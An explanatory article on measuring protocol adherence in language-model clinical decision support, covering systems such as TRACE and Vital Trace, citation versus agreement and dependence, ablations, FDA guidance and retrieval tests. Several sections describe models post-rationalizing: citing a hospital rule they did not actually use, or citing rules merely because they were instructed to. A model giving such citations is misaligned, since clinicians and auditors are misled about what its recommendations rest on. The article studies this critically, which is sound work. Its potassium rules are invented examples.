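# Citing hospital protocols in AI clinical decision support: how adherence is measured and what the measures show

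## Hospital protocols, language models and the meanings of adherence

Clinical decision support software gives doctors, nurses and pharmacists information or advice about a particular patient while they work, such as a drug interaction alert, a reminder to repeat a blood test, or a list of treatments to consider. Some recent systems use a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. Their developers store a hospital's protocols as separate rules, give the model the rules that seem to fit the patient, and instruct it to cite them in its recommendation. They then count how often the model cites a rule and report the result as protocol adherence.

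To most clinicians, protocol adherence means roughly that the patient got the care the protocol prescribes. A model can cite a rule but recommend something different, or recommend what the rule prescribes without having used it.

### Why hospitals write their own protocols

An institutional protocol is a hospital's own written instruction for a clinical situation. It might specify which antibiotic to start for pneumonia, how much potassium to give when a patient's blood level is low, or when to call intensive care. Most protocols are based on national guidelines, which national bodies expect hospitals to adapt. In *The Core Elements of Hospital Antibiotic Stewardship Programs* (2019), the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention makes facility-specific treatment recommendations a priority and accepts that no single template will suit hospitals that differ so much in size and the care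 they give. Dutch hospitals may use the national antibiotic guidelines in full or adapt them slightly, according to *Evaluation of early implementations of antibiotic stewardship program initiatives* (2014).

Antibiotics show most clearly why protocols differ between hospitals. Resistance varies by place, so a sensible first choice in one city may fail too often in another. A hospital laboratory can record the local pattern in an antibiogram, a cumulative report of which bacteria resist which drugs. The formulary, the list of drugs a hospital stocks, also varies, and in some places the standard first-line drug is unavailable. Staffing varies too. *National Antimicrobial Stewardship Performance and Antimicrobial Use in Saudi Ministry of Health Hospitals* (Alghamdi, Algarni and colleagues, 2026) sorted hospitals by the resources behind their antibiotic programmes. The best-equipped had infectious-disease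 physicians, specialised pharmacists and microbiology support, while the least-equipped had no dedicated team and relied mainly on a trained pharmacist. A protocol that requires the ward to phone an infectious-disease consultant before starting a reserve drug would not work in the least-equipped hospitals.

Some of the variation has no good reason behind it. *Variability in Pediatric Infectious Disease Consultants' Recommendations for Management of Community-Acquired Pneumonia* (2011) found that local resistance did not fully explain the differences in consultants' advice, and suggests that much of the rest probably reflected a lack of consensus. *Appropriate use of antimicrobial prophylaxis* (2015) suggests that some local protocols may have differed from national guidelines because nobody had updated them. A local protocol is what the hospital has told its staff to do, but it isn't always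 the better medicine, and a system that follows it perfectly will also follow any mistakes in it.

Even small differences between hospitals' guidelines can matter. *Antimicrobial Use Guidelines in Large Hospitals in Switzerland* (Naef, Catho and colleagues, 2019) compared the guidelines of the country's six largest hospitals for three common infections. The preliminary analysis found significant differences, although the drug regimens were often similar. In England, each NHS trust has its own antimicrobial guidelines and formulary. Respondents in *Perspectives of clinical microbiologists on antimicrobial stewardship programmes within NHS trusts* (2015) described this as a major issue for junior doctors, who rotate between trusts and have to learn the local practice each time.

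A language model that serves many hospitals has the junior doctor's problem with every query. Its parametric knowledge, which it learned in training rather than read in the prompt, is a blend of textbooks, papers and whatever hospital documents were public. *TRACE* (Qu and Färber, 2026), which describes a system of that name, observes that institution-level formularies and protocols are rarely explicit in such training data. Guidelines also change often. *Expertise Is What We Want* (Al-Dajani, Duchicela and colleagues, 2025) reports that one alliance of US cancer centres made more than 200 updates to its nearly 90 guidelines in a single year, while individual institutions interpret the guidelines differently and adopt changes on their own schedules. The answer that follows the protocol on a given ward on a given day may therefore be last year's national guideline with two local amendments,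 which a model cannot be assumed to have learned.

### From protocol to cited recommendation

The usual remedy is to give the model the text of the hospital's protocol at the time of the decision. This takes four steps, and often five.

Someone, or some program, first splits the protocol into rules. A rule is one stored unit with an identifier, a trigger (the patient findings that make it apply) and an action. The sample rule in TRACE has the identifier SEPSIS_V1. Its trigger is a blood lactate above 4 or a mean arterial pressure below 65, both danger signs in severe infection, and its action is fluids plus broad-spectrum antibiotics. A simpler rule will do for the argument here. It is invented, and nobody should treat a patient with it:

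> **K-07 (invented example)**
> Trigger: blood potassium of 3.0 to 3.4 mmol/L; estimated kidney filtration rate (eGFR) of at least 30; patient able to swallow.
> Action: give potassium chloride 20 mmol by mouth once; measure potassium again after 4 hours.

The 20 mmol dose is deliberately unusual. Many hospitals would start with about 40 mmol at that level, but suppose this one treats a lot of frail older patients and prefers a small dose with an early recheck. A model relying only on its training would tend to recommend 40 mmol, so a recommendation of 20 mmol is some evidence that the model used the protocol.

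The second step is selecting rules, because a hospital has far more than any one decision needs. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a document store and adds the results to the model's prompt before the model answers. The search commonly ranks passages by how similar they are in meaning to the query. Qu and Färber argue that this often retrieves text that is clinically irrelevant or wrong for that moment in the patient's stay. They instead use a router, a component that chooses which rules to pass on, in their case by matching new findings against triggers. The router in TRACE is itself a prompted call to the same language model, so it can also make mistakes. A rule that the router selects for the current decision is called an activated rule. When the laboratory reports a potassium of 3.2, K-07 should be activated.

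Next, the system assembles a prompt from the activated rules, a summary of the patient and the most recent events. It instructs the model to write a recommendation and cite the identifiers of the rules that justify it. Some systems also check the recommendation. TRACE does this with an auditor, a separate prompted model call that runs only if the first model's token probabilities suggest uncertainty or the recommendation includes a high-risk intervention. The auditor compares the recommendation with the rules and with the patient's allergies and active problems.

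*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes systems that write an answer first and then search for documents to support it. Those citations cannot reflect how the model reached the answer, because the search came afterwards. A model that cites while it writes might be citing documents it used, but Wallat and colleagues stress that this is not guaranteed.

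In other designs, code makes the decision instead of the model. The Large Language Expert of Al-Dajani and colleagues, built at the company Color Health, uses a language model to answer fixed questions about the patient record with "yes", "no" or "unknown". Ordinary code then evaluates the guideline's logic on those answers. Its developers also rank protocols, placing the hospital's own rules above the national ones. When two rules conflict, the system either applies the one from the highest layer or shows the conflict to the clinician. The developers acknowledge that a local rule can unintentionally override part of the logic in a lower layer. MedDEx, the system in Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, divides the work similarly. The model reads the record, code selects the treatment pathway, and the model writes the plan from the options the code allows.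 Identical inputs always lead to the same pathway. In such a system, changing a rule's logic almost necessarily changes the selected pathway for patients to whom that logic is relevant, although the model can still misread the record or garble the plan. The cite-the-rule design gives no such assurance, so clinicians have to rely heavily on its citations to judge whether the model followed the rule.

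### What the citations are for

A doctor who sees "20 mmol [K-07]" can open K-07 and compare the two. This takes a few seconds if K-07 is a twenty-word rule but much longer if it is a forty-page PDF, which is one argument for splitting protocols into short rules. Citations also help months later, when a quality team audits why patients received particular treatments. Al-Dajani and colleagues add that such a review must use the protocol versions in force when the patients were treated. If the citation has no version number, the auditor would find only the current K-07, which may have changed since then.

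The third reason is legal, at least in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Federal law exempts decision support software that meets four criteria, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them. This nonbinding guidance was issued on January 29, 2026, and replaced a version from January 6. Under the fourth criterion, the software must be intended to let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them. FDA recommends, among other things, that developers identify the underlying sources, such as practice guidelines "with the date or version", and that the output include the relevant patient-specific information and flag missing inputs. It also thinks clinicians will understand a recommendation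 better if they can see how the patient's data match the guideline's criteria.

Citing a versioned rule with a visible trigger does not settle whether software is a regulated device, though it seems well suited to that criterion. FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for the review. Its list of regulated devices includes software that analyses patient information to detect sepsis and raise an alert, and citing SEPSIS_V1 would not change that. A clinician treating mild potassium loss on an ordinary ward has time to read a rule, but a system that issues a specific treatment directive there still fails the third criterion, which requires software to support the professional's judgment rather than replace it. However, where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise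 qualifies, FDA says it does not intend to enforce the device requirements.

The fourth criterion reflects a concern about automation bias, people's tendency to over-rely on suggestions from an automated system. FDA distinguishes errors of commission, where the user follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, where the user fails to act because no prompt came. A citation can help with errors of commission if the user reads it, but not with errors of omission, because a rule that the router never activated produces no citation to check. The cited source also may not be the real basis of the recommendation. FDA's examples of software that fails the criterion include a mammography tool whose users cannot tell which key variables influenced its output. A citation addresses that problem only if the cited rule influenced the output, and FDA's recommendations for meeting the criterion include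 no specific test of that.

### Five things that adherence can mean

The meanings of adherence are easier to distinguish with some notation. For one decision, let x be the patient's findings, P all the rules in the protocol, A the activated rules, C the rules the model cites, and y the model's recommendation. Each rule r has a trigger T(r) and an action a(r).

Citation is the easiest to count, since a program need only compare identifiers:

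*Citation: C and A have at least one rule in common.*

The citation rate is the share of decisions that meet this condition. Qu and Färber report it as "Protocol Adherence" in TRACE. For example, a patient might have a potassium of 3.2 and an eGFR of 18, which means badly failing kidneys. If the router matches on potassium alone and the model writes "potassium chloride 20 mmol by mouth [K-07]", the decision counts as adherent, even though K-07 does not cover this patient, whose kidneys may be unable to clear the extra potassium.

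What went wrong there is applicability:

*Applicability: x satisfies T(r) for every r in C.*

Checking whether the rule applies requires the patient's data as well as the rule's text, so an evaluator can't do it from the model's output alone. Suppose instead that the patient has healthy kidneys and can swallow. K-07 now applies, and the model cites it, but writes "potassium chloride 40 mmol by mouth [K-07]". The citation is correct, but the dose is wrong and probably came from the model's training. A hurried reader may assume from the identifier that somebody has checked the dose.

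*Support: the text of r entails s, for every statement s that cites r.*

Most evaluations of citations measure support, often with a classifier that judges whether one passage implies another. Wallat and colleagues call this citation correctness. The 40 mmol recommendation fails this test. If the model instead wrote only "potassium chloride 20 mmol by mouth [K-07]", the rule would support every word. But the recommendation would omit the recheck after four hours, which was the hospital's reason for accepting a small dose.

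*Agreement: y matches a(r) for every r in P whose trigger x satisfies.*

This formula compares the recommendation with the whole action, so omissions count. It also ranges over P, the full protocol, instead of only the rules the router found or the model cited. A model that recommends 20 mmol and a four-hour recheck therefore agrees with K-07 even if it never mentions the rule. If the router misses K-07 and the model recommends 40 mmol, the model does not agree with K-07, however many other rules it cites. Of the five, agreement is the closest to what a clinician means by following the protocol. Measuring it is laborious because somebody must first establish which rules apply to each patient. Real protocols also leave room for argument about what counts as a match.

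Finally, suppose the model cites K-07 and recommends 20 mmol with a recheck after four hours for a patient to whom K-07 applies. This recommendation passes all the earlier checks. But the patient's chart contains yesterday's order, which has the same dose and recheck time. If evaluators change the dose in K-07 to 10 mmol and rerun the case, the model still recommends 20 mmol because it is copying the order from the chart.

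*Dependence: M(x, A) differs from M(x, A′), where M is the model's output and A′ is A with a(r) altered.*

Whether a system's answers depend on the hospital's protocol matters most when the hospital revises it. A system that matched the old rule for other reasons will keep matching it after the revision. The unusual dose in K-07 makes dependence easier to notice but, as the chart shows, does not prove anything by itself. When a rule coincides with common practice, agreement is almost no evidence of dependence, because the model would have recommended 40 mmol anyway.

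Altering a rule tests a model's dependence on it better than deleting it does, because a model that used the rule the first time may produce the same dose from its training once the rule is gone. Language models' outputs can also vary from run to run, so a fair comparison needs several runs with the original rule and several with the rule altered or deleted. Dependence on the rule is not good in itself. A completely dependent model would pass on a typing error of 200 mmol, which most hospitals would want it to flag.

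The five meanings of adherence are not successive levels, because a recommendation can depend on K-07 and agree with it while citing nothing, or depend on K-07 and misapply it.

Wallat and colleagues combine several of these conditions in their definition of citation faithfulness. A citation is faithful if the source was among the documents the model retrieved, supports the statement, and causally affected it. They call the main way of failing the last condition post-rationalization, in which the model answers from its parametric knowledge and then cites a passage that seems to fit. In their example, a model asked for the capital of Germany answers "Berlin" and cites a document that names Berlin as the capital. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have already had the answer and found a document that matched. The output is the same in both cases, so comparing the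 answer with the source can't show which happened.

They derive two checks from the definition. First, if someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either change its statement or reach it another way, such as from other evidence or from memory. Second, adding irrelevant documents should not change the citation as long as the answer stays the same. They tested this second condition by planting phrases in unrelated documents. The first check is looser than dependence as defined above, because it allows the same answer if the model reaches it by a different route. That is reasonable for research on a model's inner workings, but for a hospital that has just cut its potassium dose, an unchanged answer is a failure however the model reached it. Faithfulness also leaves out applicability and agreement, so a citation of K-07 could be faithful even for the patient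 with failing kidneys.

Researchers can test whether a recommendation depends on the patient's findings as well as on the rule. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* that linking a diagnosis to medical sources does not by itself establish how individual findings affect the decision. Their emergency-care system, Decision2Care, returns probabilities for listed options instead of writing text, and completes a work-up in about two seconds, so they could remove a result and rerun the case. Without the lipase and amylase tests, which detect pancreatic inflammation, its accuracy in pancreatitis admissions fell by 54 percentage points. Removing the imaging reports or the routine blood tests made no difference. A similar experiment on K-07 would be to raise the potassium value in the patient's record to 4.0 and check whether the system still recommended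 replacement.

### Adherence before language models

Computers executed clinical rules long before language models existed. Lu and colleagues trace this approach back to the Arden Syntax and PROforma, formal languages from the 1990s and early 2000s in which developers encoded guideline logic to run on structured patient data. There was little reason to ask whether such a program had used the rule, because executing the rule was all it did. Adherence referred to what people did, and was measured by how many of the eligible patients received the care that the protocol prescribed.

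Hospital quality measures work the same way, and disputes about them are usually over the denominator. *The appropriateness of antimicrobial use in the outpatient clinics of three hospitals* (2020), a Dutch audit, identified 684 prescriptions for which a guideline existed, using national or international guidelines where the hospital had none. Of these, 266 (38.9%) did not follow the guideline. *WHO-Point prevalence survey of antibiotic use in a Senegalese tertiary care hospital* (2025) reports 62% adherence to local guidelines, compared with published figures from other African countries ranging from 39.4% in Nigeria to 88% in Tanzania. The researchers suggest that part of this variation may come from the lack of a standard criterion for compliance.

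The Saudi audit by Alghamdi and colleagues shows most clearly how an adherence rate depends on which prescriptions are counted. Of the 124,452 prescriptions reviewed, 71,413 followed a ministry or hospital protocol. Another 42,457 were for diagnoses that no available protocol covered; sepsis, for example, had no dedicated national protocol. Adherence is 87.1% without those prescriptions, above the national target of 80%, and 57.4% with them. Both figures are correct, but the first measures how often staff follow a protocol when they have one, while the second also depends on how much of the hospital's work the protocols cover. The reviewers assessed the treatment itself separately, and rated the initial regimen appropriate in 69.2% of all prescriptions.

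A citation rate uses yet another denominator, every decision the model makes, and counts a decision in the numerator if it cites any activated rule. In an invented example, a model cites at least one activated rule in 930 of 1,000 decisions, for a citation rate of 93%. Fifty of those 1,000 decisions concern patients who meet the trigger of K-07. The router activates K-07 for 30 of them, and the model recommends what the rule prescribes for 24 of those 30. The 20 patients the router misses get the textbook 40 mmol. Agreement is 80% if the evaluator counts only the cases in which the router activated the rule, and 48% if the evaluator counts every patient the hospital wrote it for. The citation rate can still be 93%, because the model had other rules to cite for the 20 missed patients.

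## Systems scored on past patient records: the TRACE citation rate

The 93% in that example is close to what Qu and Färber reported in February 2026 for the first version of TRACE. Its "Protocol Adherence" ranged from 92.1% to 94.7%, depending on which language model ran the system. They measured it on records of hospital stays that had already ended. Such a test can cover many patients without putting any of them at risk, but the records show what clinicians did, which may differ from what the hospital had told them to do.

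### Predicting the next event

TRACE predicts clinical events rather than recommending them. At each timestep, a point in the stay when new events enter the record, it uses the patient's history so far to predict the next events, such as a blood test or a drug. Qu and Färber then compare the predictions with the record. One of their scores, Recall@5, is the share of the actual next events that appear among the system's top five predictions.

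Besides the Router and the Auditor, TRACE has a Reasoner, which makes the prediction and cites rules for it, and a Steward. After any audit, the Steward updates a compact summary of the patient. The next timestep starts from this summary, so the prompt doesn't keep growing as the stay gets longer.

The best prediction of what doctors will order is sometimes the wrong recommendation. Suppose the doctors on one ward ignore K-07, the invented potassium rule, and order 40 mmol out of habit. The best prediction for their next patient is 40 mmol, but the hospital's protocol prescribes 20 mmol. A system scored on how well it predicts the record will score higher if it learns to predict 40 mmol for that ward.

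### Rules written from prediction errors

The rules in the first version of TRACE came from the same kind of data. Before the test, a fifth component called the Reflector processed the records of 100,804 patients in MIMIC-IV, a public research database from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that covers 2008 to 2019. It identified the system's wrong predictions and generated 441 rules meant to prevent similar errors.

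A rule made this way describes what tended to happen to patients with certain findings. It may well match hospital policy, because clinicians often follow policy, but no hospital committee wrote or approved it. Evaluators can't determine from MIMIC-IV how often the two match, because the dataset contains measurements, orders, treatments and clinical notes but not the hospital's protocol documents. To protect privacy, its curators also shifted each patient's dates and published only an approximate range for the true year, so even an evaluator with all of Beth Israel's old protocols would sometimes be unable to tell which version was in force when a patient was treated.

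Practice can differ widely from written policy. *Sepsis Bundle Compliance Before and After the Implementation of a Protocolized Sepsis Program* (Valean, Holzhausen and colleagues, 2025) reports one Michigan hospital's compliance with the three-hour bundle, a set of tests and treatments that the US Medicare agency expects within three hours. Compliance rose from 25% to 41% after the hospital introduced a team-based sepsis protocol, but most patients still did not get the whole bundle on time. That hospital's records would contain mostly incomplete or late bundles, so a Reflector working from them would score better with rules that predicted such bundles.

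Some of what clinicians do is also wrong. In *RealICU* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2026), senior intensive care physicians reviewed 2,196 recorded actions from MIMIC-IV, knowing how each patient's stay had turned out. They rated 72.45% of the actions as best practice, 22.36% as acceptable and 5.19% as potentially harmful. One in ten of the half-hour windows contained at least one potentially harmful action. Shen and colleagues conclude that scoring a model against recorded actions rewards imitation instead of clinical correctness. Because the physicians had the benefit of hindsight and most of the windows came from busy periods, the 5% figure may not be typical of the whole database. It is also fairly low, so a Reflector would be learning mostly from decent care. But the reviewers judged the quality of the care and did not assess whether it followed Beth Israel's protocols.

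Prohibitions are probably even harder to learn this way, because if a protocol forbids a drug in kidney failure and the staff obey, the record contains no event to learn from.

Rules learned from practice could give a committee a first draft where written protocols leave gaps. In the Saudi audit, about a third of prescriptions had no protocol to follow. TRACE could also run on a hospital's own written rules, but it isn't clear that its results would carry over. The Reflector generated its rules to predict these records better, but a written rule that clinicians often ignore would make the predictions worse.

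### What the citation rate counts

TRACE makes a prediction at every timestep, and its citation rate is the share of those predictions that cite at least one activated rule.

Qu and Färber report this figure for each version of TRACE but not for the simpler baseline systems. The omission is understandable, since a system that never receives rule identifiers has nothing to cite, but it leaves readers with no comparison for TRACE's 92.1% to 94.7%. A short program that copied the first activated identifier under every prediction, without reading anything else, would score 100% as long as the Router always activated at least one.

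The Reasoner has instructions to cite rules, so a high citation rate mainly shows that it follows those instructions. This is useful to know, because without an identifier the clinician has nothing to look up. But a high rate is only weak evidence that the citations are correct, and past a certain point a higher rate is worse.

Suppose a test has 1,000 timesteps and a careful reviewer finds that at least one rule applies at 700 of them. The model cites an activated rule at 928 timesteps, a rate of 92.8%, which is within the range reported for TRACE. Between 228 and 300 of those citations must fall at timesteps where no rule applies. Where a rule does apply, the model may still have cited the wrong one. A perfect system would have cited a rule at only the 700 timesteps where one applies and scored 70%.

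The citation rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often a rule applies. With 441 rules, at least one might apply very often in intensive care, where nearly every patient has several abnormal results. But most of the paper's patients can't have been in intensive care, although its text implies that they were. Its two cohorts add up to 201,667 patients, while the MIMIC release notes list only 73,181 intensive care stays in version 2.2 of the database, and some patients had more than one. Patients elsewhere in the hospital presumably have longer stretches in which no rule is much use.

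The model may also use rules more often than it cites them, so the citation rate isn't an upper limit on use. As noted earlier, a recommendation can depend on K-07 without citing it. In TRACE, a rule can also have an effect through the Steward. If a rule that was active on Monday influenced the patient summary, it can influence Tuesday's prediction too, when it is no longer active and the model has no reason to cite it. In the example, the 928 citations would be compatible with predictions that depended on the rules at all 1,000 timesteps or at none of them.

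### The sepsis rule and the blood cultures

One of the paper's examples shows how loosely a prediction can be tied to an active rule. With the rule SEPSIS_V1 active, TRACE predicts blood cultures, which detect and identify bacteria in the blood. The rule, as printed, prescribes fluids and broad-spectrum antibiotics but does not mention cultures.

Predicting blood cultures is sensible, since the Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), which publishes the main international sepsis guideline, recommends taking them as soon as possible and ideally before giving antibiotics. This advice is long-standing, so a model would very likely have seen it in training. Another active rule might have called for cultures, or the model might have picked up the pattern from the patient's history. The example doesn't show which of these led to the prediction, but it can't have come from the printed text of SEPSIS_V1.

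If the system predicts cultures and cites SEPSIS_V1, the timestep counts as adherent, even though the rule doesn't mention cultures and so the citation fails the test of support. It is harder to say whether the prediction agrees with the rule, because cultures normally come before antibiotics, and the system could be right about that order and still expect the antibiotics an hour later. This is a general problem with using next-event prediction to measure adherence, since a protocol prescribes a course of treatment and the score covers only the next event.

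A lactate above 4 triggers the SEPSIS_V1 rule even without any sign of infection. A long seizure can raise lactate that high, and the rule would then prescribe antibiotics for a patient who has no infection. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign warns against diagnosing sepsis from a single test, and suggests holding off on antibiotics when infection is unlikely and the patient is not in shock. The printed rule is a sample and may be simplified, but a model that followed it exactly would sometimes give worse advice than one that relied on its training.

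### What happened when the rules were removed

Qu and Färber ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time, which might show whether the rules matter even if citations can't. The full system had a Recall@5 of 0.5319. This fell by about 60% both when they removed the protocol (to 0.2134) and when they kept the protocol but removed the Auditor (to 0.2132), so the drop without the protocol isn't strong evidence for the rules.

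A system with all of its rules but no Auditor did no better than a system with no rules, which is strange because the Auditor checks only some of the predictions. Taken literally, this result implies that giving the Reasoner rules achieves nothing unless the Auditor enforces them. The pipeline may also work badly when any major part is missing, for instance because a later prompt depends on input that never arrives. Removing the protocol also affects other parts of the system, because the Router has nothing left to select and the Auditor loses most of what it compares predictions with.

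So the ablation does not isolate the effect of the rules' content. A cleaner test would keep every component and all 441 identifiers and triggers, but shuffle the actions so that each trigger led to the wrong one. Recall@5 would fall sharply from about 0.53 if the predictions depended, at least on average, on what the rules prescribe, and would stay near that level if the content hardly mattered.

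The comparison between language models also raises doubts about the metric. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight Chinese model, had the highest citation rate of the TRACE variants and the lowest recall for medications. If citing a rule meant following it, and the rules helped to predict treatment, the two scores should rise together. A single model is weak evidence, though, and DeepSeek may have had lower recall because it followed the rules in cases where the clinicians did something else, which neither score can confirm or rule out.

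Higher recall can also come with more dangerous recommendations. Shen and colleagues tested models on MIMIC-IV patients, using physicians' judgements as the standard instead of the recorded actions. When they gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a structured memory in place of the full record, its recall of the recommended actions rose from 0.152 to 0.534. The share of its recommendations that matched actions the physicians had warned against also rose, from 13.7% to 30.0%.

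### Vital Trace, the revised system

In May 2026 Qu and Färber released a revision that describes a largely different system, Vital Trace. The Router, Reasoner, Auditor and Steward remain, but 21 hand-written rules replace the 441 learned ones. The system also has a new task, which is to estimate the risk that a patient will need breathing support, kidney support such as dialysis, or drugs to raise blood pressure within the next 6 or 12 hours. A fourth target, deterioration, covers any of the three. The tests used intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV and eICU, a database covering 208 US hospitals.

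Because the rules were written by hand, they don't merely describe past practice, but they aren't any hospital's policy. Qu and Färber based them on standard clinical ranges and designed them to work on both databases without modification. Rules that suit 208 hospitals unchanged can't contain much that is specific to any one hospital.

The rules also do not prescribe treatment. For example, a mean arterial pressure below 65 triggers SHOCK_03, which raises a score for unstable circulation, one of five scores from 0 to 5 that the Steward keeps for each patient. The rule also lists fluids and blood pressure drugs as possible interventions, but only for testing and interpretation. Agreement therefore has no clear meaning here, and one can at most check whether the risk estimates move the way the rules imply. The outcomes that Vital Trace tries to predict are still treatments that clinicians chose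 to give.

The main argument for the design is that people can inspect and change it. A clinician can read all 21 rules in a few minutes, and a hospital can edit one without retraining the model. At each step, the system records the patient's findings, the activated rules, the five scores and the predicted risks. In one example from MIMIC-IV, a patient's lactate rises from 3.3 to 4.4 and shock rules activate before the blood pressure has clearly dropped. When the pressure falls to 60, SHOCK_03 activates, and the predicted risk peaks around the time the patient receives blood pressure drugs. As the patient recovers, a recovery rule activates and the scores fall. A reviewer could follow this record much more easily than a long free-text conversation between models.

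Such a record is valuable, and its list of activated rules reliably shows which rules the Reasoner was given. The list does not show that the Reasoner used them, because a model that already associates rising lactate with danger would raise its estimate at the same moment without them.

The record can also leave out rules that apply, because the Router can activate at most three at a time. A hypothetical patient with persistently low blood pressure, rising lactate, fast breathing, low oxygen, worsening kidney function and abnormal inflammatory markers would meet the triggers of at least eight of the 21 rules, so at least five would never reach the Reasoner. The limit affects the sickest patients most, because they tend to meet the most triggers.

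### Violations in place of citations

The citation rate would be an even weaker measure in Vital Trace than in TRACE. The Reasoner's prompt includes an instruction to cite only activated rules, so if the Reasoner follows it, any citation satisfies the old metric. The revision replaces the citation rate with a protocol violation rate and an audit failure rate. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B, the model that did best in Vital Trace. AUROC measures how well the system ranks risk, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The brackets give 95% intervals.

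| Records and system | AUROC | Violations | Audit failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, single model | 0.614 [0.413–0.776] | not reported | not reported |
| MIMIC-IV, free-form agents | 0.768 [0.517–0.827] | 33.1% | 16.4% |
| MIMIC-IV, Vital Trace | 0.834 [0.739–0.935] | 7.1% | 9.2% |
| eICU, single model | 0.487 [0.174–0.606] | not reported | not reported |
| eICU, free-form agents | 0.535 [0.371–0.583] | 19.6% | 14.9% |
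| eICU, Vital Trace | 0.637 [0.442–0.836] | 6.3% | 8.7% |

The free-form agents are several copies of the model that exchange ordinary text instead of structured messages.

The appendix that reports the two rates presents them as measures of safety and reliability but gives no formula for either, so what counts as a violation is not fully clear. Audit failures are the easier of the two to define. The Auditor compares the Reasoner's output with the activated rules and is prompted to flag any important risk that the predicted actions do not address. Fixed code then makes the final pass or fail decision, and the model's comments are supporting notes. This audit improves on counting citations because it checks the content of the prediction and can catch omissions. But the Auditor receives only the activated rules, so it can't fail a prediction for ignoring a rule that the Router left out.

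If violations and audit failures are both measured as shares of the same predictions, neither can simply be a subset of the other. Llama 3.3 70B had fewer violations than audit failures on MIMIC-IV, but the smaller Llama 3.1 8B had more, 17.6% against 14.3%.

Whatever the violation rate measures, every model tested in Vital Trace had a lower rate than every free-form system on both databases, though the smallest gap on eICU was only half a percentage point. Some of the advantage may come from the second attempt that Vital Trace gets when a prediction fails its audit. Qu and Färber give no intervals for these rates, and their intervals for AUROC are wide. On MIMIC-IV the AUROC interval for Vital Trace overlaps with the one for the free-form agents, and on eICU it extends below 0.5, so its predictions there may be no better than chance. The best result also depends heavily on the model. None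 of the other six models tested in Vital Trace scored above 0.66 on MIMIC-IV, which is worse than Llama 3.3 70B with free-form agents. All seven are open-weight models from 2025 or earlier, and current models might behave differently.

The new ablations have the same problem as the old ones. Every part seems to help, but the results don't show that the protocol matters more than the others. Removing the protocol lowers the AUROC on MIMIC-IV from 0.834 to 0.762, while removing the Router, the Auditor or the patient memory instead gives 0.767, 0.752 and 0.759. AUPRC, a second accuracy score that is more sensitive to rare events, is lowest without the Auditor, at 0.294, compared with 0.298 without the protocol and 0.333 without the Router. The error in the predicted probabilities rises by about the same amount in all four cases. These numbers do not fit Qu and Färber's account, which says that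 losing the Router or the protocol does the most damage to AUPRC, while losing the Auditor mainly makes the predicted probabilities less reliable.

The revision also adds a counterfactual test, in which the researchers change a patient's data towards recovery and check whether the predicted risk goes down. For instance, they raise a mean arterial pressure below 65 to 75. They make similar changes to lactate, kidney function and breathing. With Llama 3.3 70B on MIMIC-IV, the risk moved in the expected direction in 85.2% of the checks.

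This is a useful test of whether the predictions depend on the patient's condition, but it can't show whether they depend on the protocol, because the 21 rules stay the same throughout. Any model that associates low blood pressure with danger should do fairly well, and when the same Llama model was run outside the four-part system, its predictions moved in the expected direction 71.3% of the time. To test whether the protocol matters, the researchers would have to leave the patient's pressure at 60 and change SHOCK_03.

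## Tests of retrieval and routing: whether the right rule reaches the model

Changing SHOCK_03 could affect a prediction only if the Router had passed that rule to the model. Likewise, if a hospital rule such as K-07 never reaches the prompt, the model relies on its training, however closely it follows the rules it does receive. Most tests of retrieval and routing use national guidelines or medical reference works instead of a hospital's own protocols. Those documents are longer than a local rule, and the models have already learned much of their content.

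### How software selects a rule

Many systems use similarity search. An embedding model, a program that turns text into a list of numbers, converts the description of the patient and every stored rule into vectors, so that texts about similar things get similar vectors. The software then scores each rule by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors and passes the k highest-scoring rules to the model:

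*sim(q, r) = (q · r) / (|q| |r|), where q is the patient's vector and r the rule's.*

This score measures whether two texts are about the same thing, not whether the patient meets the rule's trigger. Suppose the hospital has another invented rule, K-11, for patients with a potassium of 3.0 to 3.4 and an eGFR below 30. Its action is to give no potassium and phone the kidney team. K-07 and K-11 share nearly all their vocabulary, so they will get nearly the same score for a patient with a potassium of 3.2 and an eGFR of 18. If k is 1, the search may well return K-07 instead of K-11, because it never checks whether the patient's eGFR is below 30.

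In some systems, including TRACE, a language model makes that comparison by reading the triggers or protocol titles and picking those that seem to apply. But it can get a comparison wrong or overlook a rule in a long list.

Ordinary code can also select rules, provided someone has written each trigger as a logical condition:

*A = all r in P for which T(r) is true of x̂, where x̂ is the patient as the system has recorded them.*

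Code will compare 18 and 30 correctly. It will still select the wrong rule if someone coded the condition incorrectly, or if x̂ differs from the real patient x, for example because the eGFR is in a scanned letter that the system never read.

### What experts found in the retrieved passages

In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical experts judged the passages that a typical similarity search returned for 200 medical questions, half from real patients and half in the style of US licensing exams. The researchers listed the facts that an adequate answer to each question must contain, and the experts counted a passage as relevant if it supported at least one of them. Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions none were. On average, the 16 passages covered 40.7% of the required facts.

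Some searches returned passages on the wrong topic. A search on whether poison ivy is contagious returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama-3.1-8B, the smaller of the two models tested, used them in its answer.

A failed search can also be worse than no search. When the search missed a required fact, Llama-3.1-8B included that fact in 39.4% of cases, compared with 46.7% when it answered the same questions without retrieval. GPT-4o showed a smaller drop, from 58.1% to 56.4%. A hospital system that misses K-07 but returns three other rules might therefore do slightly worse than the same model without retrieval, although nobody appears to have tested this with hospital rules.

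Kim and colleagues then tried to improve retrieval by having the model reason about the case before searching and by training a filter on the experts' judgements to remove irrelevant passages. In 27 published clinical cases, the share of the top eight passages that were relevant rose from 41.7% to 53.7%, but the number of cases with no relevant passage went from five to six. In one case, the model first suspected parvovirus, so it searched for parvovirus and never retrieved the evidence for the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis.

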